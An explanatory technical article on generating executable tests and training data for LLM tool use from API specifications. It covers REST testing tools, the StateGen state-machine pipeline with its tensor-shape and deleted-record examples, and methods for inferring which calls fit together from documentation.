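# Generating executable tests of LLM tool use from API specifications

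## What does it mean to generate a tool-use test from an API specification?

A large language model (LLM) by itself only produces text. To change a database record or place a phone call, it has to use other software through an application programming interface (API), the set of calls that one program offers to others. Developers call this tool use. A test of tool use gives the model a request, lets it make calls, and checks whether the right thing happened. People have written most of these tests one at a time, but since 2025 several research groups have used programs to generate them from API documentation.

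The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets language models discover and call external tools. A single tool call is simple. In the weather example in *Tools* (2026), part of the standard, the model produces a tool's name, `get_weather`, and one argument, the location New York. A client program sends these to the server that hosts the tool, and the server returns a few lines of text with the temperature.

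An API specification is a document that lists the available calls. An MCP server supplies it as a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description, a schema of its parameters (their names, their types and which are required) and, optionally, a schema of its output. Web APIs usually use the OpenAPI format, formerly called Swagger. According to *Automated Test Generation for REST APIs* (2022), an OpenAPI specification lists the operations, the input and output data types and the possible return codes.

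An API specification leaves out much of what a user needs, starting with the order in which to call operations. OpenAPI has a "Link object", which the OpenAPI Initiative's *Implementing Links* describes as a way to relate two operations at design time, but links are optional. In 2024 the Initiative released Arazzo, a separate format for sequences of calls, which it presented in *Meeting Orchestration Needs with Arazzo* (2024). The need for a separate format suggests that ordinary specifications don't carry this information. They also lack constraints that tie one parameter to another. *RESTest*, a paper on a testing tool, counts 31 input parameters in YouTube's search operation, of which 25 take part in at least one such constraint, and OpenAPI has no formal way to express them. For side effects, MCP allows optional annotations about a tool's behaviour, but clients must treat them as untrusted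 unless they come from a trusted server.

### The four parts of a test

Take a service that stores session records, with one call to create a record, one to read it and one to delete it:

```
s = create_session(title="cohort A")
r = get_session(id=s.id)
delete_session(id=s.id)
```

The server generates the identifier when it creates the record, so nobody can fill in the second line beforehand. If the read comes before the creation, there is nothing to read, and if it comes after the deletion, it returns an error. The specification still allows all of these orderings, because it requires only that `id` be a string. The testing literature calls `create_session` the producer of the identifier and the two later calls its consumers.

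MCP has recently made this dependence more visible. Its July 2026 version removed sessions from the protocol (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so a server can no longer rely on the connection to relate one call to the next. A shopping-cart server, for example, should return a basket identifier and accept it as an argument in later calls. The protocol treats this identifier as an ordinary string, and the model has to include it in those calls.

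Whether an operation is valid can depend on reusing the identifiers that earlier calls created. In *From Stories to Bugs*, Weiss, Elyasaf and Weiss (2026) ran the same kind of dependent operation on web services with and without this reuse. All 250 operations were valid with reuse, and none were valid without it.

Turning the three lines above into a test requires four things. The starting state is whatever exists before the model acts, such as a database with two older records. The instruction is the request in natural language, here to store a session called "cohort A", read it back, then delete it and report the title. The reference program is a program known to run and to do what the instruction asks, in this case the three lines themselves. The oracle is the recorded outcome or rule used to judge whether an answer is right. Here it might require the title "cohort A" and a database that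 again holds only the two older records. This oracle is weak because the deletion undoes the creation, so a model could pass by making no calls and copying the title from the instruction.

### Request first or program first

In forward construction, as in real use, the request comes first, and the test writer then works out which calls would satisfy it. The writer must also set up a state in which those calls succeed, predict the result, and recheck all of it when the API changes. Ceccato (2025), in *Building your Automated Test Case Generation Tool for REST APIs with RestTestGen*, calls manual test writing "limiting and costly" even for ordinary API testing, where no natural-language request has to match the calls.

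The effort of writing tests seems to shape which ones people write. *Evaluating LLMs on Sequential API Call Through Automated Test Generation* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2025) examined 140 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test of tool use. The tasks averaged 2.5 calls each, but the average number of values passed from one call to another was 0.00, so none of them asked the model to feed the output of one call into a later one. The tasks came from two subsets of the leaderboard, "parallel" and "multiple", and the figure may not hold for the rest. Test writers probably favor independent calls because they can get each one right separately, whereas a chain of five calls requires them to track the state after every step.

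In reverse generation, a generator first produces a program of calls that fit together, runs it, and records what happens. The instruction is then written to describe that program. At least one program is therefore known to run from the given starting state, and the expected outcome is recorded from that run. In forward construction, the author has to make sure such a program exists and predict its outcome. Reverse generation does not guarantee that the instruction will specify that program uniquely. A randomly assembled program may also do nothing that anyone would want done, whereas a request that a person thought of has a purpose.

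An LLM could also write the programs straight from the documentation. Huang and colleagues tried this with GPT-4.1 for comparison. Many of the programs needed repair because they defined variables wrongly, made improper calls, or included random elements that would have made the same test pass on one run and fail on the next.

### Where the method comes from

Software testers faced the ordering problem long before it arose in LLM tool use. In object-oriented programs, a test is typically a sequence of method calls, and for many programs most sequences are illegal. *Finding the Needles in the Haystack* (Artzi, Ernst and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of a small database engine. Before a test can send a query, it must create a driver, open a connection with a string that begins with "jdbc:", and create a statement object. A generator that chooses calls at random will almost never complete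 these steps.

The classic remedy is model-based testing, in which a program derives tests from a model (not a language model, but a compact description of the software's legal behaviour, such as the rule that `close()` cannot come before `open()`). Somebody has to write that model, and Artzi and colleagues thought most programmers were unlikely to do so. Their tool, Palulu, inferred a model from one example run of the software. It recorded the calls made on each object and merged them into a graph whose edges are method calls and whose nodes represent states an object can be in. A random generator then extended earlier call sequences along the edges of the graph, executed each new sequence, and discarded those that raised an error. It occasionally left the graph so that the tests would not merely repeat the example. For one set of complex classes, Palulu produced legal inputs within seconds,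 while an expert had needed thirty minutes to produce a single one.

The same problem arose again with web services, in a form closer to tool use. Most web services follow a style called REST, in which a client sends requests to create, read, update or delete items on a server. Testers usually have no access to the server's code and work from the service's OpenAPI specification.

RESTler, which Atlidakis, Godefroid and Polishchuk (2018), in *REST-ler*, built for this purpose, works bottom-up. It starts with single requests and makes longer sequences by appending one request at a time. A request *r* may follow a sequence *s* only if

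CONSUMES(*r*) ⊆ PRODUCES(*s*),

that is, only if the responses in *s* have already supplied every type of object that *r* needs. RESTler fills the remaining parameters from a small dictionary of values and sends the whole sequence to the server. If the last reply has a success code (in the 200 range), the sequence stays in the pool for further extension.

Atlidakis and colleagues tested how much RESTler gains from respecting dependencies between requests and from using the server's replies. They planted a bug in a 189-line blog service and generated all sequences of up to three requests. The bug appeared only when a client updated a post and supplied its current checksum, which could not be guessed and had to come from an earlier response. When RESTler ignored dependencies, it reached 130 lines of the service's code at every sequence length and never found the bug. When it respected dependencies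 but ignored the server's replies, it reached about 150 lines and found the bug, but needed more than 4,600 tests and 1,750 seconds. When it used both, it reached the same coverage with fewer than 800 tests in 179 seconds.

RestTestGen, presented in *RESTTESTGEN* (Viglianisi, Dallago and Ceccato, 2020), reads the entire specification and builds an operation dependency graph before it sends any requests. Each operation is a node, and an edge runs from operation *n*₂ to operation *n*₁ when a field in the output of *n*₁ also occurs in the input of *n*₂. Testing starts with the operations that depend on no others. Among these, RestTestGen tests creation first, then reading, updating and deletion. When an operation succeeds, RestTestGen stores the returned values for reuse and removes the node, which frees other operations for testing. The exact test order therefore depends on which operations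 succeed during the run.

Such a graph gives an overview that bottom-up extension lacks, but its quality depends on the specification. *Morest* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a demonstration API for a pet shop. Both an order and a pet have a field called `status`, so matching by name makes the search for pets depend on looking up an order, though the two statuses mean different things. Another edge leads from looking up a pet to adding that same pet to the shop, which always fails because the pet is already there. Morest generates sequences from an initial graph, then adds or removes edges according to the server's replies. On six services, it successfully called on average 153% more operations than RESTler and 232% more than RestTestGen. Huang and colleagues classify Morest as a bottom-up method, but Liu and colleagues present it as a combination of bottom-up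 extension and the graph-based approach, which seems more accurate.

Schemathesis, an open-source testing tool, builds a state machine from OpenAPI links, according to its manual, *Stateful testing*. Each link becomes a transition that is available only after the right response has come in. Without such connections, requests with random identifiers can return many "404 Not Found" replies.

### When the model is under test

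All of these tools look for faults in the API. A bad sequence of calls does little harm, because a tool like RESTler discards it and tries another. A test of a language model assumes that the API works and looks for faults in the model, so several practices that are harmless in API testing become harmful.

A status code in the 500 range means that the server failed internally, and RESTler's prototype counted only these errors as bugs. Codes in the 400 range mean that the server rejected the request. Viglianisi and colleagues acknowledge that an outside tester can't tell whether a bad test or a defect in the API caused the rejection, and they assumed the test was at fault. In their trial of RestTestGen on 87 public APIs, 435 tests ended in such rejections, and the tool successfully called 625 of 2,612 operations, about 24%. That is a respectable yield for finding bugs. But a reference program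 that might be wrong is useless for testing an LLM, because its flaws would be counted as the model's failures.

The oracle also has to do more, because grading a model requires knowing the right answer, including the changes that the calls should leave on the server. A bug-finding tool can report a crash without knowing the right answer, since a crash is a fault whatever the caller intended. The values in the calls have to be realistic too. RESTler fills text fields with strings such as "sampleString", which work for testing a server but would be odd in an instruction to an assistant. The instruction must also convey every value that the model cannot look up or infer, or the model cannot solve the task.

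REST testing deals with creating, reading, updating and deleting, but Huang and colleagues argue that these operations are only part of what models do with tools. In a program that multiplies tensors (arrays of numbers with several dimensions), for example, whether the next call will run depends on the exact shape of the last result. Matching field names can't ensure that the shapes are compatible, so the generator has to keep track of the computation.

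Huang and colleagues built the StateGen pipeline to meet these demands. Somebody first models each API by hand as a state machine, which describes what exists at a given moment and how each call changes it. StateGen then starts from a random state and builds a trace (an ordered sequence of calls with their arguments) bottom-up, adding only calls whose parameters the current state can supply and favouring combinations that have come up rarely. It may split the trace into an if-branch and an else-branch. It runs the finished program and records the outcome as the oracle, and two LLM agents, one writing and one criticising, turn the program into an instruction. Huang and colleagues used StateGen to make StateEval, a benchmark of 120 tasks that cover a web service for session records, tensor operations in the PyTorch library, and speech tools from the company ElevenLabs, which models reach through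 MCP. Each path through a program contains five calls. Huang and colleagues concede that modelling by hand is laborious, but it is done once per API, whereas a hand-written suite requires manual work for every test.

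## How does a state machine keep a generated sequence of calls valid?

In a state machine for an API, each call is a transition from one state to the next. A generator that tracks the current state can work out before each step which calls would succeed, so it doesn't have to produce broken sequences and throw them away.

*Turnslide* (Fainman, Kadlecová and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an API for controlling a car. Its state consists of three yes-or-no variables, which record whether the doors are locked, whether the brake pedal is down and whether the engine is running. `startEngine` has a guard, a condition that the state must meet before the call can go ahead. Here the doors must be locked and the pedal down. `lockDoors` and `pressBrakePedal` have no guard, so a generator can call them in either order, with other calls in between, but it can't call `startEngine` until both conditions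 hold. Many other generators sample from a graph of tools whose edges show only which tool may follow which. An edge from `pressBrakePedal` to `startEngine` can't express that the doors must also have been locked earlier.

Fainman and colleagues generated training data rather than tests. They fine-tuned small language models on conversations generated with either a tool graph or a state machine, and compared them with models trained on data that had no sampled call sequence. The tool graph raised accuracy by an average of 7.9 percentage points (standard error 3.2) and the state machine by 10.1 (standard error 2.6), so the difference between the two methods could be due to chance. The state machine's lead was largest for a trading API, where models got 54.2% of whole conversations right, compared with 41.5% with the tool graph. The tool graph did better for a file system, whose calls depend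 little on state, with 84.5% compared with 80.2%.

### StateGen's formal model

Huang and colleagues write the state as *S* = (*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ). Each *s* stands for one thing that exists at a given moment, either a local variable in the program or something outside it, such as a record in a remote database. A call *o* is a function

*o* : 𝕊 × ℙ → 𝕊,

where 𝕊 is the set of all possible states (the state space) and ℙ the set of all possible parameter values (the parameter space). The function takes the current state and the call's parameters and returns a new state, in which some items may be new, changed or gone. StateGen keeps the current state in a record called the state schema.

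If *t* calls in a trace affect the variable *s*ⱼ, its final value is

*s*ⱼᵉ = *o*ⱼᵗ(*o*ⱼᵗ⁻¹(… *o*ⱼ¹(*s*ⱼ⁰))).

Here *s*ⱼ⁰ is the initial value, and the superscripts number the calls that affect this variable in the order they occur. Suppose the variable is the collection of records in a session service, and it starts as {A, B}. Creating a record turns it into {A, B, C}, and deleting that record turns it back into {A, B}. A read in between doesn't change the collection, so it doesn't appear in the formula. The formula also leaves out the parameters, which often come from other variables. The deletion, for instance, needs the identifier that the creation returned.

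A call is a partial function, defined only for some combinations of state and parameters, although the function notation taken literally would mean that every call works in every state. The compatibility check tests whether the current state can supply valid values for all of a call's parameters.

The car's three variables have only eight combinations, so the whole machine would fit on paper. Microsoft documents a testing framework that applies every input from each state until it has explored every state it can reach. Such exhaustive exploration is impractical for tensors, whose shapes can vary without limit. StateGen instead samples individual paths and calculates each new state as needed.

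### The trace loop

StateGen builds a trace of *n* calls as follows:

1. It starts with an empty trace and a random initial state, which can include user-defined parameters and items that already exist on a server.
2. It goes through the API's calls and keeps those that pass the compatibility check.
3. It chooses one of these, with a preference for combinations that have been rare so far.
4. It updates the state schema with the effects of the chosen call.
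5. It appends the call to the trace and returns to step 2, until the trace has *n* calls.

For StateEval, *n* was five. The table below shows one possible run for a simplified service that starts empty and can only create, read and delete records.

| Step | Records before | Calls that pass | Call chosen | Records after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | create | create | A |
| 2 | A | create, read, delete | read | A |
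| 3 | A | create, read, delete | delete | none |
| 4 | none | create | create | B |
| 5 | B | create, read, delete | read | B |

The published pseudocode has no rule for a state in which no call is valid. That can't happen in this service, because creating a record is valid in every state. An API without such a call would need a suitable initial state, or a way to abandon a trace and start again.

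*Empirical Comparison of Black-box Test Case Generation Tools for RESTful APIs* (2021) reports that RESTler's exhaustive mode appends every compatible request to every existing sequence. StateGen instead extends a single trace. It uses the state machine to predict whether a call will succeed, rather than trying the call on a server, and runs the program only after completing it.

### How a call can fail to fit

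How much the compatibility check achieves depends on which kinds of misfit it can detect. There are at least five.

| Misfit | Example | Information needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing value | Reading a record before any call has returned an identifier | Which values exist so far |
| Wrong type | Passing a list to a parameter that takes a string | The types in the specification |
| Right type, wrong meaning | Passing a pet's `status` where the call expects an order's `status` | What each value stands for |
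| Violated numerical constraint | Applying a filter that is larger than the image | The sizes of the current values |
| Object no longer exists | Reading a deleted record | What earlier calls have done |

In languages with a rich type system, a generator can find many plausible call sequences from types alone. In *Generics-Aware Fuzz Target Generation for Rust Libraries via Structured API Analysis*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare the output type of every function in a Rust library with the parameter types of the others, and assume a mismatch unless they can confidently establish a match. They treat each match only as a candidate, because two functions with matching types may not work together in a particular sequence. In Rust, passing a value to a function can transfer ownership of it, after which the caller can no longer use it.

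A value with the right type but the wrong meaning is harder to catch, because the call may succeed. *STT-Arena* (2026), a benchmark of tool use in changing environments, has an LLM try every tool with valid and invalid inputs before an environment is admitted. The prompt's examples of invalid inputs are missing parameters, wrong types, nonexistent identifiers and out-of-range values, all of which a well-built tool should reject with an error. A tool that accepts an order's status as a pet's status returns no error, so this check could miss the mistake. Someone who writes a state machine by hand can prevent such mix-ups by treating the two statuses as different kinds of value, even though the specification declares both as strings.

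Some calls that will fail can be detected from the call alone, but others can be detected only by also checking the service's state. *High Fidelity Models for Large Scale Stateful Services (Operational Systems)* (Jaber, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a state machine for Amazon's storage service S3, which keeps objects under names called keys, inside containers called buckets. The paper lists six yes-or-no conditions for a simplified read request. Four concern only the request, such as whether the bucket name is well formed. The other two, whether the bucket exists and whether it contains the key, also depend on the state. Only 21 of the 64 combinations of these conditions can occur, partly because a bucket with an invalid name can't exist, and the request succeeds in two of the 21. A checker given only the request can rule out malformed names, but it can't tell a successful read from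 one whose bucket or key is missing.

### Following a tensor's shape

Numerical constraints matter most in the PyTorch part of StateEval. Consider a batch of eight colour images, each with three channels (red, green and blue) and 32 × 32 pixels. PyTorch represents the batch as a tensor of shape (8, 3, 32, 32). The following program passes it through three operations:

```
x = torch.rand(8, 3, 32, 32)
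a = Conv2d(3, 16, kernel_size=5)(x)   # (8, 16, 28, 28)
b = torch.flatten(a, start_dim=1)     # (8, 12544)
c = Linear(12544, 10)(b)              # (8, 10)
```

`Conv2d` slides small filters, called kernels, across each image. This one takes three channels and produces sixteen, using kernels of 5 × 5 pixels. With no padding around the edges and a step of one pixel, a kernel of width 5 fits into a row of 32 pixels in 32 − 5 + 1 = 28 positions, so each image shrinks to 28 × 28. Flattening then puts each image's 16 × 28 × 28 = 12,544 numbers in a single row. `Linear` multiplies each row by a matrix of weights, which works only if the layer takes 12,544 input features.

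The argument types don't determine how many features the `Linear` layer needs. `x`, `a` and `b` are all tensors, and 12,544 is an integer. If the layer took 12,000 features, every argument would still have the right type, but PyTorch would raise an error. The right number depends on the padding chosen two steps earlier. With two pixels of padding on each side, the convolution would keep the images at 32 × 32, and the `Linear` layer would need 16,384 features.

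Matching shapes also don't show that a program does what was intended. Without the flattening step, a `Linear` layer with 28 input features would still run, because PyTorch applies the layer to the last dimension, which has size 28. The result would have the shape (8, 16, 28, 10) and mean something quite different, but a compatibility check would accept both programs.

### Solving one step or the whole graph

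When StateGen reaches the `Linear` layer, the shape (8, 12544) is already in the state schema, so it can read the number of input features from there. At each step, StateGen works out only which calls and parameter values are valid next, which Huang and colleagues call lazy evaluation. They chose this approach because solving the constraints of an entire call graph in advance would take a lot of computation.

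As a contrasting case, they cite *NNSmith* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2022), which generates random neural networks to find bugs in deep-learning compilers, the software that turns neural networks into efficient programs. Users write a specification for each operator, giving the conditions its inputs must meet and a rule for calculating the output's shape. Of the 73 specifications, 59 took no more than four lines of code each. The conditions for `Conv2d` consist of nine inequalities.

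NNSmith also adds one operator at a time, but it leaves the sizes open. In the example above, the image's height and width would be unknowns *h* and *w*, and the kernel size an unknown *k*. The convolution would add the condition that the kernel fits into the image, and the `Linear` layer would add an equation for its number of features *f*:

*f* = 16 × (*h* − *k* + 1) × (*w* − *k* + 1).

At each insertion, NNSmith uses the Z3 solver to check whether all the conditions collected so far can hold together. It assigns actual numbers only once the graph is complete.

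This lets a later operator influence earlier ones. For example, reshaping a tensor to 62 × 62 × 2 requires exactly 7,688 elements. While the earlier sizes are still open, a solver can look for values that produce this total. StateGen has already fixed the sizes by then, so the reshape passes only if the tensor happens to have 7,688 elements. Otherwise, the generator has to pick another shape or another call. The resulting program is still valid, but programs that depend on a specific early choice will be rare. NNSmith can also insert an operator before existing ones, which a generator that only appends calls can't do.

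The Z3 solver tends to return boundary values, such as 1 for every dimension of a tensor, which makes the tests monotonous. Liu and colleagues' NNSmith therefore adds random ranges for the sizes after building the graph. If no solution satisfies all of these ranges, it drops half of them at random and tries again. For paths of five calls drawn from six operations, lazy evaluation is probably a better choice than a solver.

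### Reading a deleted record

Here the calls from the session example appear in a different order:

```
s = create_session(title="cohort A")
delete_session(id=s.id)
r = get_session(id=s.id)
```

The last line fails because the remote record is gone, even though the local variable `s` still exists and `s.id` is still a session identifier with the correct type and format. The state schema therefore has to include external items as well as the program's own variables. When StateGen adds the deletion to a trace, it has to remove the record from the schema so that a read of that record no longer passes.

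RESTler's rule is that earlier responses must have supplied every type of object a request needs. This sequence satisfies the rule because the creation supplied a session identifier. The three calls (create, read and delete) can form 3⁵ = 243 sequences of length five. If the service starts empty, the rule allows the 81 that begin with a creation, but only 51 of those can run if every read and deletion requires a record that exists at that moment. The other 30 include a call that needs a record when none is left.

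Testers of web services sometimes use a deleted resource on purpose. *MINER* (2023) describes a check that creates a resource, deletes it and then tries to access it. If the server doesn't reply with an error in the 400 range, the tester records a possible leak of private data. Schemathesis runs a similar check, and in its ordinary tests it marks deleted identifiers so that it is less likely to reuse them. A generator of reference programs must not use deleted identifiers at all, unless the task is meant to involve handling an error.

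### The three modelled APIs

The three APIs in StateEval differ in where the state resides and in what can go wrong.

The Session Service comes from the EvoMaster Benchmark, a collection of web applications for research on automated testing. It manages user sessions for cBioPortal, a website for cancer genomics data, and stores them in a MongoDB database. Its documentation is under 600 lines, short enough to include in a prompt. Huang and colleagues modelled five calls. Most of the relevant state is in the database, and the typical failure is a call that refers to a missing record. Some of the programs that language models generated in the tests also had this error. They tried to read missing records and then crashed on the empty result.

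The PyTorch state machine covers six calls. Four manipulate tensors, and two, `Linear` and `Conv2d`, compute with them. The state consists of tensors in the program itself, and the state machine has to track their shapes and values.

The third API is the ElevenLabs MCP server, from which Huang and colleagues also chose six calls. In their motivating example, the available calls search for a voice, turn text into speech, convert speech into other speech, isolate a voice and place a phone call. A user wants to have a text read aloud in a professional feminine voice and then make a phone call. The search has to come first, because the text-to-speech call needs a voice. The state machine therefore has to track whether an item is text or audio, and properties such as which voice belongs to it. These tools are less strict about their inputs than PyTorch is, so a wrong argument often causes no error,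 and the phone call goes through in the wrong voice.

### Valid according to the state machine

StateGen adds only calls that pass the check, so its traces are valid by construction. By induction, every call in a trace will succeed if the initial state in the schema matches the real one, the check passes only calls that would really succeed, and every update reflects what the call really does. These premises all concern how well the state machine matches the API, which the loop can't test.

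If the state machine lacks a guard, StateGen may produce a program that fails on the real service, and running the program will reveal the mistake. If the state machine gets an effect wrong, for example by not recording that deleting a folder also deletes the files in it, every later check in the trace relies on a false state. A guard that is too strict is the hardest mistake to notice, because it keeps some valid sequences out of the test suite without causing any run to fail.

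Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their state machines may differ subtly from the real environments. Partly for this reason, they take the expected outcome from an actual run rather than from the predicted final state. In *Turnslide*, Fainman and colleagues don't verify the state machine before generating conversations from it, and they warn that any errors in it could carry over into the data.

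A faithful state machine can require a lot of detail, as Amazon's experience with S3 shows. The operation that reads an object has 21 input parameters, and the correct response can depend on how the object was uploaded. Suppose a client requests the first 5,242,881 bytes of an object, together with its checksum. If the object is no larger than that, S3 returns all of it with the checksum. If the object is larger, S3 returns the requested bytes without a checksum, unless the client uploaded the object in parts and the first part was exactly that size. Jaber and colleagues send every test request to both the service and the state machine and compare the responses. When the responses differ, the service, the state machine or both may be wrong. StateGen's runs also compare the state machine with an implementation, but only on sequences that the state machine already allows.

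Some tools use the API's replies to correct their description of it. Schemathesis adds a rule to its schema for an operation, such as a required field or an upper limit, after the API rejects a single request that should have been valid and returns the reason in a format the tool recognises. This can supply a missing condition, but it doesn't correct a rule that is too strict, because the tool never sends the requests that the rule wrongly excludes.

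One can also build the environment to fit the state machine. *WEFT* (2026) describes a system for training tool-using models in which an LLM agent infers the state transitions from a set of tools. The system then generates a working server and tests it by comparing query answers with the stored state and checking updates against database changes and later reads. Huang and colleagues did something similar for ElevenLabs, replacing the remote service with a local stand-in and adapting the documentation to match. A task that runs on the stand-in is solvable there, which is enough for a test on the stand-in, but the same task may fail on the commercial service.

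Even an accurate state machine guarantees only the properties it represents. Liu and colleagues found that 56.8% of the 20-operator networks they generated produced infinities or undefined values somewhere in the computation when they used PyTorch's default starting weights. All the shapes matched, and the networks ran without an error. A test built on such a program could have undefined values as its expected result. StateGen's tensor programs are much shorter, so they probably have this problem less often, but checking shapes alone wouldn't prevent it.

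## Can documentation alone show which calls fit together?

Writing a state machine by hand is feasible for the six ElevenLabs calls in StateEval, but hardly for thousands of tools. Many generators therefore derive a dependency graph from the documentation, much as RestTestGen does. The graph has an edge from each tool to the tools that can use its output.

Most systems of this kind produce training data for tool-using models. Like test generators, they need calls that fit together, but a mistake matters less because a bad example is only one of thousands in a training set.

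Documentation often describes a tool's inputs but not its outputs. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that of 1,856 tools from 100 MCP servers, only 234 (13%) had an output schema. For the rest, a generator has to infer the output from the tool's description, or call the tool and look at the reply.

### Matching by meaning

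Yang, Le and colleagues (2025), in *ToolMind Technical Report*, built a graph from more than 20,000 functions that they found in public datasets. They proceeded as follows:

1. A language model fills in missing descriptions and types for each function's inputs and outputs.
2. An embedding model converts each parameter's description and type into a vector **v**, a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
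3. For two functions *i* and *j*, ToolMind compares every output *y* of *i* with every input *x* of *j* and keeps the highest cosine similarity, *s*ᵢⱼ = max cos(**v**(*y*), **v**(*x*)). This measure equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. If *s*ᵢⱼ exceeds a fixed threshold, ToolMind proposes an edge from *i* to *j*.
4. A language model reviews the proposed edges and rejects some of them.

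ToolMind then samples chains by random walk. Each walk follows edges between functions for 5 to 20 steps and can visit the same function only a limited number of times.

Because the formula takes a maximum, one matching pair of parameters is enough for an edge, even if the second function has three other required inputs that nothing supplies. The functions also can't run, so a language model generates their replies. A model simulating a booking service may well accept an identifier that the real service would reject, leaving the false edge undetected.

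How strict a similarity threshold is depends on how similar random parameters are. Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, compared 98.9 million pairs of parameters and found a mean similarity of 0.34. They grouped related parameters using a threshold of 0.6, which only 2.1% of the pairs exceeded, though that is still about two million pairs. They looked through the resulting groups and saw no obvious errors, such as city names mixed with airport codes, but they had no labelled answers to check the groups against.

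### A false edge and a missed edge

Khandelwal, Punnavajhala and colleagues (2026), in *ToolWeave*, mention a hotel search and a restaurant booking whose parameters are both called `id`. Written as a program, the false edge between them looks like this:

```
h = get_hotel_id(name="Harbour View")   # returns id, a string
reserve_restaurant(id=h.id)             # takes id, a string
```

A hotel ID and a restaurant ID can have the same name and type in the documentation, and if both descriptions just read "the ID", comparing the text won't distinguish them either. If a program passes the hotel ID to the call that books a restaurant table, the call fails when the two kinds of ID look different. But if both lists count up from 1, hotel 412 shares its number with restaurant 412, and the program books a table at an unrelated restaurant without any error.

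A program that matches fields by name can also make the opposite mistake and miss real links. Among Korean public-data services, an education service returns the name of a region as `ctpvNm`, another service takes the same information as `rgn`, and a third calls it `SIGUN_NM`. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs*, therefore instruct their language model to match fields by meaning and ignore differences in name. This works only if the documentation explains what each field means.

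Some dependencies involve no parameter. *EnvFactory* (2026) describes `delete_all_notes`, a tool with no input or output. Parameter matching does not connect it to any other tool, although calling it affects whether later calls can find a note. *EnvFactory* therefore uses a language model after the matching step to add missing edges and remove spurious ones.

### What experienced readers find

For *In-N-Out*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2025) had two experienced software developers label which links between 550 APIs are real. Each candidate link joins one output parameter to one input parameter. There were far too many candidates to read, so automatic filters narrowed them down first. Of the APIs, 93 are real web APIs from NESTful (including 55 that Lee and colleagues added), and 457 are from AppWorld, which simulates nine apps such as Amazon and Spotify.

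| Stage | NESTful | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| All output–input pairs | 279,928 | 1,916,351 |
| Suitable types and domains, similarity of at least 0.5 | 73,526 | 428,040 |
| Relevance score of at least 0.3 from GPT-4o mini | 3,066 | 48,757 |
| Labelled a strong link | 1,011 | 15,623 |
| Labelled a weak link | 928 | 17,231 |

A strong link always supplies what the input needs, and people would naturally use it. For example, the access token from an Amazon login goes into the call that shows an order. A weak link works only sometimes, such as when an email address is needed and the text of a note might contain one.

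The table suggests that text similarity is weak evidence that two calls fit together. The developers eventually accepted only 2.6% of the NESTful pairs and 7.7% of the AppWorld pairs that had passed the rules and the similarity threshold.

The number of real links the filters discarded is harder to estimate. Lee and colleagues set the thresholds so that every link in the collections' existing call sequences survived. They also inspected 100 discarded pairs from each collection and found none that a developer would use. But finding none in a sample of 100 is compatible with up to about 3% of the discarded pairs being real links. In AppWorld, 3% would be about 56,000 missed links, more than the developers found in total.

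The developers initially disagreed on 28% of the NESTful pairs and 19% of the AppWorld pairs, and settled their disagreements by discussion. Sometimes the documentation doesn't contain the answer. One Goodreads tool returns both an `author_id` and an `author_legacyId`. Another requires an `authorID`, which according to its description "can be obtained through other endpoints". Neither a person nor a model can tell from this which of the two identifiers to use.

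### How well language models recover the links

Lee and colleagues tested models on 300 pairs from each collection, split equally among strong links, weak links and non-links, so guessing would get a third right. All the pairs had already passed the filters, which makes the test difficult. GPT-4.1 classified 70.0% correctly in NESTful but only 47.7% in AppWorld. After training on labelled pairs from the same collection, the smaller model Qwen2.5-32B reached 76.3% in NESTful and 94.7% in AppWorld. When trained only on the other collection, it reached 74.3% in NESTful and 66.3% in AppWorld. The drop in AppWorld suggests that the model had partly learned how the developers labelled that collection. Today's models would probably do better, but they can't resolve cases like the Goodreads one from the documentation either.

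The model trained on the other collection made both kinds of mistake. In AppWorld it missed 46% of the strong links between different apps, compared with 18% within the same app. In NESTful it labelled 48% of the non-links within a domain as strong. For example, it linked the `entity_id` from an airport search to the `sky_id` of a price calendar.

An imperfect graph is still useful. Lee and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a tool with a missing input and asked which of five shortlisted tools could supply that input. When the shortlist was based on text similarity alone, the model chose correctly in 57.3% of the AppWorld cases. Moving tools with a predicted link to the top of the ranking raised this to 73.0%, and using the developers' links instead raised it to 82.8%. In NESTful, the corresponding figures were 68.7%, 79.1% and 79.9%.

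They also asked GPT-4o mini to propose chains of five tools, which is close to what a test generator has to do. From AppWorld's documentation alone, 5.6% of its proposals were valid, compared with 30.6% when the prompt included the developers' links. A simple program that follows the links in the graph would never propose a chain that the graph doesn't contain, so it seems safer to use language models to judge individual links and ordinary code to chain them.

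Judging every pair of tools is impractical for very large libraries. The 50,011 tools in *ParaAgent* (2026) form 2.5 billion ordered pairs. Its pipeline first shortlists pairs by their schemas and text similarity. Three language models then vote on each shortlisted pair, and a fourth breaks ties. This produced 147,503 links. In 43,087 of them, the second tool requires a value or state that the first produces. The rest only reflect a usual order. About a third of the tools had no links. Some may be independent, but the shortlist or the judges may also have missed their links.

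### Trying the links on live services

If the tools can run, a generator can test a link by using it. *GOAT* (Min, Jung and colleagues, 2025) starts by linking every tool's output to every input of every other tool, then filters the links with three checks, each needing more computation than the last. First, a similarity filter with a deliberately low threshold removes clearly unrelated pairs. Next, a language model reads the documentation and rejects implausible links. Finally, for each remaining link, a language model makes up arguments for the first tool and calls it, puts part of the reply into a call to the second tool, and checks that this call runs and follows sensibly from the first.

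Kim and colleagues measured how much difference such testing makes. Their system, EDGE, covers 2,318 tools for Korean public data, including laws, company disclosures and traffic. For each tool, a similarity search shortlists 25 others. A language model then scores the feasibility of each candidate link from 0 to 1, and those scoring at least 0.3 enter a provisional graph.

EDGE then runs paths through this graph on the live services, 500 in each of 100 rounds. It represents what it knows about a link's success rate as a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. The distribution starts as

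Beta(1 + 2*s*, 1 + 2(1 − *s*)).

Successes increase the first number, and failures increase the second. A type mismatch adds 1.5 to the second number, but a rate limit adds only 0.1, because a busy server is weak evidence that the link is wrong. After at least two trials, EDGE removes a link if the probability that it works more than half the time is below 30%.

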